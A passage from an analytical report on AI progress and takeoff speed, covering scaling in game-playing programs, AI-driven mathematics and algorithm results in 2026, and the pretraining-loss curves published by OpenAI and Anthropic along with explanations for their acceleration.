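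On the slope, a Hex program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that a player with twice the compute would also win two-thirds of the time in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Training in Hex may amount to collecting a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to compute, although Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

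Jones also varied the amount of search during play. A program given ten times as much training compute could play as well as before with about a fifteenth of the compute during play. This held until the program was hardly searching at all. By the same rule, a program with a hundredth of the training compute would need about 225 times as much search to play as well. Jones was surprised that compute during play could so easily replace training compute, having thought of it as much cheaper. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to cover all positions.

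Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained over 2,000 programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board that rotates. Until the programs played almost perfectly, ratings in both games rose by about 220 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, less than half the rate in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why ratings rose faster in Hex.

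In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that larger networks for Checkers and the African game Oware got better up to a certain size and then abruptly worse. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the game's ceiling wasn't the cause. Both games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, which therefore come up very often in training. The largest networks became better at judging these unimportant late positions and worse at judging the early ones that decide the game. Someone who saw only the decline could easily have mistaken a training problem for a limit on skill.

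### Crossing the human level

None of these curves visibly changes shape at the human level. KataGo's rating rises in a nearly straight line with each doubling of search, from below the top professionals to far above them. Jones looked for sudden jumps that might mark a key insight and found none between random and perfect play.

In chess, where returns do diminish, they diminish on both sides of the human level. Laskos's 2013 test with the engine Houdini 3 covered a very wide range. The first doubling of search, at a rating of about 1,300, was worth 303 points, and the last, at about 3,100, was worth 79. The doubling that took Houdini past the best human ratings, from about 2,780 to 2,910, gained 134 points. The one before had gained 136 and the one after gained 115. (Laskos's test measured only differences, so the position of the human level on this curve is approximate.)

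Progress in chess also continued despite diminishing returns. In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess computer Belle, ran matches between versions that searched to different depths and found that the gains began to tail off at ratings above about 2,000. Programs still went on to gain well over 1,000 points, because computers got faster and programmers found better methods.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without any human games. It took 21 days to reach the level of AlphaGo Master, which was already far stronger than any person. Another 19 days, which nearly doubled the training time, added about 330 Elo points. A version that learned from human games improved faster at first but ended up weaker. So human knowledge gave the program a head start, but human skill didn't limit what it could learn.

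This is decent evidence against a general law that progress slows at top-human level. It is weaker evidence about today's language models, which learn largely from human writing and often from human judgments of their work. In Go, the rules determine who wins, so the program's feedback stayed just as accurate after it surpassed every human player.

### Limits of the analogy

A computer can simulate a game perfectly. Braun's program played 3.25 million games of chess in two and a half days, all under exactly the rules of a real match. A program for designing medicines or running a company can't train this way, because any simulation of a body or a market leaves things out.

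A game also has a clear result, but the feedback can still go wrong. At one stage, Braun left the ends of very long games out of the training data, so that these noisy positions wouldn't dominate it, and searched them less deeply. The program then became bad at finishing games it was winning. More games hit the length limit and were scored with a rough estimate, and these unreliable scores made the program even worse. At the worst point, more than a third of the new training positions were scored this way. Such errors would be more common and harder to notice in fields without rules that settle who won.

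No program can do better than perfect play, and chess engines seem to be close to it. Their slowing gains are therefore a poor guide to AI research, where nobody knows how far away the limit is. Go and the larger Hex boards, where programs could still improve a lot, are probably better guides to the early stages of progress.

The most important difference for takeoff speed is that playing strength doesn't lead to better algorithms. Self-play is a kind of feedback loop, because a stronger network improves the search and the search gives the network better examples to learn from. But the learning method and the chips stay the same, so the loop never gets faster. The estimate of *r* for chess software measures the work of human programmers. Braun's program eventually levelled off, and Braun expects more training of the same kind to add only tens of points. Braun thinks gaining hundreds would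 probably require changes to the training recipe, which a chess program can't make.

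## Mathematics and algorithm discovery at and beyond expert level

Mathematics is closer to AI research than board games are, because it has no known ceiling comparable to perfect play and one proof can make the next easier to find. Some mathematical results are also algorithms, which could in principle make computing more efficient.

### From exam questions to open problems

An ordinary test needs an answer key, so it can contain only questions that someone has already solved. Once a system answers nearly all of them, the test stops being informative. This happened quickly to Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch released the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026),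 and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. The next model can improve on that score by at most 2.4 points.

Open problems have no answer key, but people or programs can check a proposed proof. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a successor benchmark of 68 significant problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and the Lean proof checker can verify the result.

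djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, made a broader count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that AI systems and people, many of them working together, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. The record for a whole year had been four, so the recent pace is 16 times that of the best earlier year. Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 in the entire period from 1992 to 2025. The most famous problem on the list, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models.

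Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the AI results were therefore not counterexamples, where a single lucky construction can disprove a general claim.

These counts measure output, but to estimate returns we also need to know how much effort went in and how often it failed. The best figures come from OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 papers on 372 open problems, analysed in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to about 6% of all the problems it tried. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same,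 a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, though it excludes the cost of training the model.

### Rates of discovery in different fields

In the METR study *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Cunningham and Rush looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms by checking whether the slopes changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

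Reports of security flaws had risen sharply:

| Software | Flaws in all of 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Counted up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cURL (file transfer) | 9 | 36 | 24 June |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 | 5 August |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342 | 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August |

The extra flaws seem to matter less on average. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws with signs of AI involvement were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of known flaws grew 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew only 10%. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, so this gap may narrow.

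Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but a count of papers doesn't show how valuable they are. On five well-known lists of open problems, AI had helped settle only three entries in 2026.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the speed of training a small language model, the speed of a commercial optimisation program, and the strength of the Stockfish chess engine on fixed hardware. Stockfish had gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and its developers credited a language model with just one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Cunningham and Rush call the result a puzzle, because researchers had already used AI to set records on several optimisation problems at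 little cost. They suggest that people may have spent much more on finding security flaws than on improving algorithms, that some fields may be harder for language models, that some of the data may be poor, or that AI companies may be keeping better algorithms secret. Secrecy is quite plausible for training methods, so the public record may understate progress in the algorithms that matter most for takeoff speed.

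By December the mathematical findings were badly out of date. In August, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, chosen in 2000, were still open, including the Riemann hypothesis. Algorithms had advanced too, but mainly in theory. AI had beaten long-standing limits on how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, whereas most of METR's series track how well actual programs perform.

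### A tiny improvement to 3SUM

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, or a trillion steps for a million numbers. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm could lower the exponent to any constant below 2. A similar hypothesis set the lowest possible exponent at 3 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

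Experts believed these hypotheses mostly because many good researchers had failed to beat the limits. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that these failures were never mathematical evidence. The belief partly reflected people's ability to find algorithms.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses by simplifying and strengthening an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's Claude. The running-time exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement removes about 1% of the steps. Halving the steps would take a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. These figures ignore constant factors, so the new algorithm may well be slower than the standard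 one on any list that anyone will ever use.

The central step is a faster way to multiply an *N* × *D* matrix by a *D* × *N* matrix when *D* is much smaller than *N*. The product has *N*² entries, but 3SUM requires only about *N*²/√*D* of them. Calculating those entries one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* operations. A fast method from 1982 takes slightly more than *N*², because it calculates the whole product. Claude's algorithm follows the fast method but skips operations that contribute only to unwanted entries, which cuts the total to about *N*²/*D*^0.063. This holds only if *N* is at least *D*^18. Even when *D* is 10, *N* would have to be at least 10^18, and the saving would be about 14%.

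The gain in knowledge was large because computer scientists had spent decades proving links between problems. They had shown that a fast algorithm for this matrix task would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP, and took this as evidence that the matrix task was hard. When the task turned out to be easier than expected, the same proofs yielded faster algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list faster methods for many other problems, including one used to compare RNA structures.

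Fischer (2026) notes in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that, because of this result, many earlier hardness proofs no longer show that a problem is hard, since they assumed one of the two hypotheses. Researchers now have to find out which of the affected problems have faster algorithms.

The discovery may not have been far beyond human ability. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Within six weeks of their paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to sums of any larger odd number of terms.

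An exponent of 1.9992 may not be the lowest possible either. Reading the list takes *n* steps, and nobody has shown that 3SUM needs many more on an ordinary computer. The rate of improvement can change greatly over time, as it did for matrix multiplication. The best exponent fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but according to Cunningham and Rush, the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total.

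### The Fourier transform and other bounds

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it throughout computing and communications. The standard fast algorithm takes about *n* log *n* steps for a signal of *n* samples. In October, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes slightly fewer steps. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives its running time as *n* times log *n* raised to the power 0.9999999999999, and doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

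Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved the full answer for linear circuits, the standard mathematical model of such algorithms, according to Andreas Maier's December article *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. The transform can be computed in about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations, and no algorithm of this kind can use fewer. The table compares the savings, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms.

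| Problem | Steps before | Steps now | Saving at *n* = 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3SUM | *n*² | *n*^1.9992 | 1.1% |
| APSP | *n*³ | *n*^2.9995 | 0.7% |
| Fourier transform, October | *n* log *n* | *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999 | less than a trillionth |
| Fourier transform, November | *n* log *n* | *n* √(log *n*) | 78% |

For the Fourier transform, an almost useless first improvement in October led to a substantial one in under two months. Progress on the exponent then stopped for good for linear circuits. A forecast based on the October result would have badly underestimated the next improvement, and adding the second result would not have revealed the limit. That limit might not hold outside linear circuits. Similarly, mathematicians had proved that 3SUM needs about *n*² steps in some restricted models, and the new algorithm gets around those proofs by using operations that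 the models exclude.

Other results had equally lopsided returns. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists an AI algorithm for multiplying whole numbers that at first lowered the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 1.6 × 10^−55. In late October OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to satisfy a set of logical conditions grows like 2^(*cn*) for *n* variables, with *c* a fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives a new bound in which *c* shrinks extremely slowly as *n* grows. If we ignore constants, *c* falls from about 0.97 for a million variables to 0.84 for a trillion, and the calculation is hopeless at either size.

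Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find some. That could take a long time, and AI might also do much of the work.

### A threshold, a stock or continuing growth

Recent results make it look as if AI has crossed a threshold in mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open since 1946. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that counterexamples to two more old conjectures, one of them 153 years old, followed in late July. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten advances that took only about $2,000 worth of model output in total.

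Discoveries can rise suddenly even when ability rises steadily. Suppose that problems are spread evenly along a scale of difficulty, with ten at each point, and that people have solved everything up to 100. If a model's ability rises by 5 points a month, it solves nothing new until it reaches 100, where the unsolved problems begin, and then solves 50 new problems a month. So the count of resolved problems is good evidence that AI passed top-human level in parts of mathematics, but weak evidence that it improved faster afterward.

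Further progress depends on how many problems lie just above that level. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and expected this to leave a core of difficult problems that mark the limits of mathematical knowledge. AI may be using up a stock of problems in a similar way. Many of its proofs apply known techniques where no specialist had thought to use them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". If AI mostly finds overlooked combinations of existing ideas, returns should fall once it has tried the promising ones.

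New results also supply techniques that could replenish the stock. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that one week after the unit distance result, human researchers adapted its main idea to disprove another major conjecture. In OpenAI's October release, the proof about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release.

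There was little sign of exhaustion by December. The October release included a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis that Tim Santens, another mathematician quoted by Proofs and Prompts, had considered "complete science fiction". The full proof came about six weeks later. But six months is too short to distinguish a long but temporary wave from lasting growth, and the top-100 count will soon be unable to distinguish them either. At the recent pace, its remaining 68 problems would be solved by the end of 2027, so the count would have to fall even if AI kept improving.

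The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 unsolved problems, though solving thousands of obscure ones might add less to mathematics than one major theorem. A better test would be to give each new model the same list and budget, and to rerun old models as the literature grows. If old models solved more after reading new proofs, that would show that discoveries were making further discoveries easier.

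### Fields without a proof checker

Cheap, reliable checking helps AI improve in two ways. First, it lets developers train models on results that people would struggle to grade. Cunningham and Rush suggest that the move from imitating human writing to training on checked results may explain why language models began to make discoveries. Second, it makes a low success rate tolerable. OpenAI's model fully solved about one in 17 of the open problems it tried. That rate is acceptable if a failure costs a few hundred dollars and nobody mistakes it for a success, but it would be far too expensive if every attempt required a clinical trial.

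Even in mathematics, checking is not yet complete. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the problems in the October release came with a full Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. People can check the proofs that lack a full Lean version, but far more slowly than AI can produce them.

Results probably have to be easy to check for gains to come this fast, but METR's study suggests that this isn't sufficient. Anyone can time a program or have two chess engines play each other, yet neither the optimisation software nor Stockfish showed any acceleration by August. Some of those programs may be close to their limits, and some may have attracted little AI effort. Improving a program that experts have tuned for years may also be harder for AI than finding a proof.

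Mathematical skill carries over only partly to other work. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates separate versions for mathematics and software. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This result doesn't show that training in mathematics failed to help with software.

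Ideas in AI research are harder to test than those in mathematics but easier to test than those in medicine, because the experiments are easy to score but use scarce chips. The mathematical results make it more likely that AI will have good ideas for such experiments. They don't make the experiments faster, and a 1% saving on 3SUM doesn't directly help train the next model.

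## Pretraining loss against compute and time

Pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting unseen text, can keep falling after every exam and list of open problems has become too easy to measure the model's progress. AI companies rarely publish it, but OpenAI did in November 2026, and Anthropic followed less than two weeks later. Their records are direct evidence of whether gains from compute and algorithms are shrinking at the frontier.

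### What the loss measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates how likely each possible next token is. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model's loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. Averaging this loss over every token in a test text gives the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

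A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens take fewer bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of AI's progress comes from training better compressors, and that developers' many other methods mostly harness the resulting intelligence.

A small drop in the average loss can reflect a large gain in ability, because most tokens are easy to predict and only a few require insight. Suppose that one token in 50 in a mathematical proof depends on the right idea, and that a new model gives those tokens a probability of 50% where the old one gave 5%. The average loss falls by only ln(10) ÷ 50 = 0.046, but the new model produces the right idea ten times as often.

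### Scaling laws

As training compute grows, loss tends to follow a power law:

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is compute, and *A* is a constant. *E* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because some text is unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict the name a programmer will pick for a variable. The rest is the reducible loss, and α (alpha) determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Better algorithms act like extra compute, so *C* can also stand for effective compute.

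Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. That is about 100 times as much if α is 0.15, and about a million times as much if α is 0.05.

| α | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss | Compute needed to cut it by 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 29% | 100 times | 5 million times |
| 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
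| 0.05 | 11% | 1 million times | 10^20 times |

Both 0.05 and 0.15 come from well-known studies. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that loss fell as a power law in compute, training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, and their formula included no irreducible loss.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published what people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data, their fit was

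loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 411 ÷ *D*^0.28

If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) = 0.15. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 was reducible. A hundred times more compute would have lowered the loss to about 1.81.

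The two exponents conflict less than they seem to, because Kaplan and colleagues applied theirs to the whole loss rather than only the part above a floor. At 10^20 operations, within the range they studied, the Chinchilla law also implies that 1% more compute cuts the whole loss by about 0.05%. At Chinchilla's scale, which is several thousand times more compute, a 1% increase cuts it by only 0.02%. A law without a floor would have fitted the smaller models well but overestimated the returns to further scaling.

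Neither study's constants apply to today's models, which use different designs and data. But people who assume that returns to scaling diminish usually have a curve of this shape in mind.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI scored 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.94, mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary writing. The typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

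Most of the fall in pretraining loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the loss record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because only a few models come after the break. METR puts it between 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

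Standard scaling laws would suggest the opposite pattern. If effective compute grows tenfold every year and α is 0.15, each year removes 29% of the remaining reducible loss. A reducible loss of 0.4 would then fall by 0.12 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.06 in the third. To keep the yearly drop constant, effective compute would have to grow by a larger factor each year.

The slow years are as odd as the fast one, because a drop of 0.022 a year is far less than a scaling law would predict for a company whose effective compute was growing tenfold a year. We can also use the formula to calculate how much effective compute would have to grow to explain the whole fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76, which took about three and a half years. The answer depends on the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. The table assumes that α is 0.15.

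| Assumed irreducible loss | Total growth in effective compute | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 | 7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 21 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.6 | 82 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.65 | 310 times | 5.1 times |

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, so the irreducible loss is presumably lower. In every row, growth since GPT-4 averaged less than the roughly tenfold a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the field. The steep fall in 2026 could therefore be OpenAI returning to an older trend. But the exponent in this calculation comes from web text and 2022 methods. With an α of 0.10 and an irreducible loss of 0.65, growth would have averaged about twelvefold a year, and OpenAI would be slightly ahead of the trend.

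### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

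Each company measures loss on its own code, so a lower loss at one company doesn't mean its model is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, notes that only the slopes are comparable. Even the slopes can mislead, because a company with more predictable code has less loss to remove. The safest comparison is between each company's pace in 2026 and its own earlier pace.

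### Explanations for the break

The explanation that matters most for takeoff speed is that AI now helps to improve pretraining. If it does, the feedback loop in the growth models has already begun to show in the loss curve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. But this forecast is about later progress, and the fall in 2026 could have started without much help from AI.

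The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had been unable to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. In this account, OpenAI then solved the problem and could use all the improvements and chips at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The timing fits the break in METR's graph. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which is long enough for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months. gw treats this account as the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

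The newsletter SemiAnalysis gives independent support for the first half of this account. It reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that for 18 months OpenAI's models improved only through later stages of training. Meanwhile, Anthropic, xAI and Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs, which fits METR's observation that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026. OpenAI's reuse of one base model also means that several points on the flat part of its curve are repeated measurements of that model, so they contain less information about the old trend than the same number of points from separate base models would.

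A larger training run alone could explain much of the break. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was larger than OpenAI's other models then and had a loss of about 0.876. More than a year later, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss. If OpenAI had kept building on GPT-4.5 instead of returning to a smaller base model, the curve would have bent earlier and less sharply.

OpenAI may also have trained its recent models on more code, which would improve their prediction of code more than their prediction of everything else. Training data can matter a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They compared the models on benchmarks rather than on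 a fixed test text, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data.

Finally, the break could be partly a measurement artefact, as Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 1.01. An uncorrected change would therefore hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early trend look too flat and the later break too sharp. It would not create the fall after February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

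These explanations are compatible, and each of them predicts something that the companies could check.

| Explanation | What more data would show if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| AI-assisted research | Loss is lower than before at the same training compute, many of the responsible changes came from AI, and other companies speed up too |
| A larger training run | New and old models lie on a single curve of loss against compute |
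| Recovery from failed scaling | Most of the improvements date from before 2026, and the fall slows once OpenAI has used them up |
| A focus on code | Loss on other kinds of text falls much less |
| A measurement artefact | The break shrinks on a larger test set, with loss measured per byte of text instead of per token |

The most useful of these would be the plot Raschka asks for, with training compute instead of release date on the horizontal axis. It would separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. It would not show who or what found those methods. To learn that, outsiders would need the companies' own research records.

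For now, recovery from a stall and larger runs together explain the timing and the difference between the companies, without any acceleration from AI. The best reason to suspect another factor is that Anthropic also sped up, though more mildly, without a comparable stall to recover from.

### What a unit of loss buys

Equal drops in loss don't always produce similar gains in ability, so loss isn't a good guide to takeoff speed. The table lists some of OpenAI's pretraining losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The figures are from oaoage.

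| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed and the score rose by 22 points. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

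Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Among other things, it teaches models to reason at length before answering. A base model's loss can't reflect this because it is measured before that stage, without letting the model reason first. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, since it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

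Even within pretraining, nobody has a good theory of which abilities come at which loss. In a comment reproduced by Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted where on OpenAI's scale particular capabilities would fall. Pachocki's expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates from a pattern that people recognised only afterwards. At METR's fitted pace for 2026, models would go from a loss of 0.76 to that range in about five months.

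### Progress at a fixed loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's record partly to propose that companies agree on limits to how low they push loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. How much such limits would slow progress depends on how fast models improve while their loss stays the same.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss on text newer than anything in its training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. A linear formula based on the base model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the finished models' ECI scores.

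At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that if this result also holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov used three collections of text (code, web text and miscellaneous material), and the choice made little difference to the result. Losses on the three were strongly correlated, which makes a code-only improvement less likely in general but doesn't rule out that OpenAI changed its training data in early 2026.

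Ivanov doesn't know whether the 52% holds for closed models. Release date stands in for everything that improved over time apart from loss, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and imitation of stronger models. The figure could be lower for a company at the frontier, which has no stronger models to imitate. But under a cap on loss, such a company would probably move money and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed loss could be faster than it was when companies were improving both. Kaplan raises this as an objection to capping loss alone, because reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous way to make models capable. Companies could also game a cap. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it was.

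The 52% figure is evidence that a flattening loss curve wouldn't stop progress, since about half of past progress, at least in open models, came from sources other than lower loss. But returns to those sources may also diminish, and Ivanov's data cover only 18 months of them.

### Why capability scores didn't break with the loss

The sevenfold acceleration did not appear in models' test scores, although it should have if a lower loss makes models more capable. According to Techkoll, neither ECI nor METR's capability index has a break in its trend in early 2026.

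Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, and both indices let models write as many tokens as are useful. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of these tokens in some years and mostly from better base models in others.

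Suppose that better use of long answers added 12 points to a company's score in 2025 and better base models added 2, and that in 2026 the contributions were 4 and 10. The score rose by 14 points in both years, although the base models' contribution grew fivefold.

The slow years fit this account. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro that December, the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models rose from 147 to 155, according to Epoch AI, while the loss of their base models barely changed.

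The timing of each company's acceleration also points to changes in training methods. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, each company doubled its pace only once, which is much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than two successive doublings at the frontier would be.

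METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports. One way to test the hypothesis is to give old and new models the same benchmarks with a small, fixed limit on output length. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should start rising faster in 2026, when loss starts falling faster. If they don't, the large fall in loss improved general ability less than its size suggests, perhaps because much of the fall was specific to code.

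The hypothesis also implies that index scores may not keep rising at the same steady rate. OpenAI's improvements have so far come alternately from base models and reinforcement learning. If base models kept improving at their 2026 pace while reinforcement learning returned to its 2025 pace, the scores in the illustration would rise by 22 points a year instead of 14, even though neither source would be improving faster than it had before.

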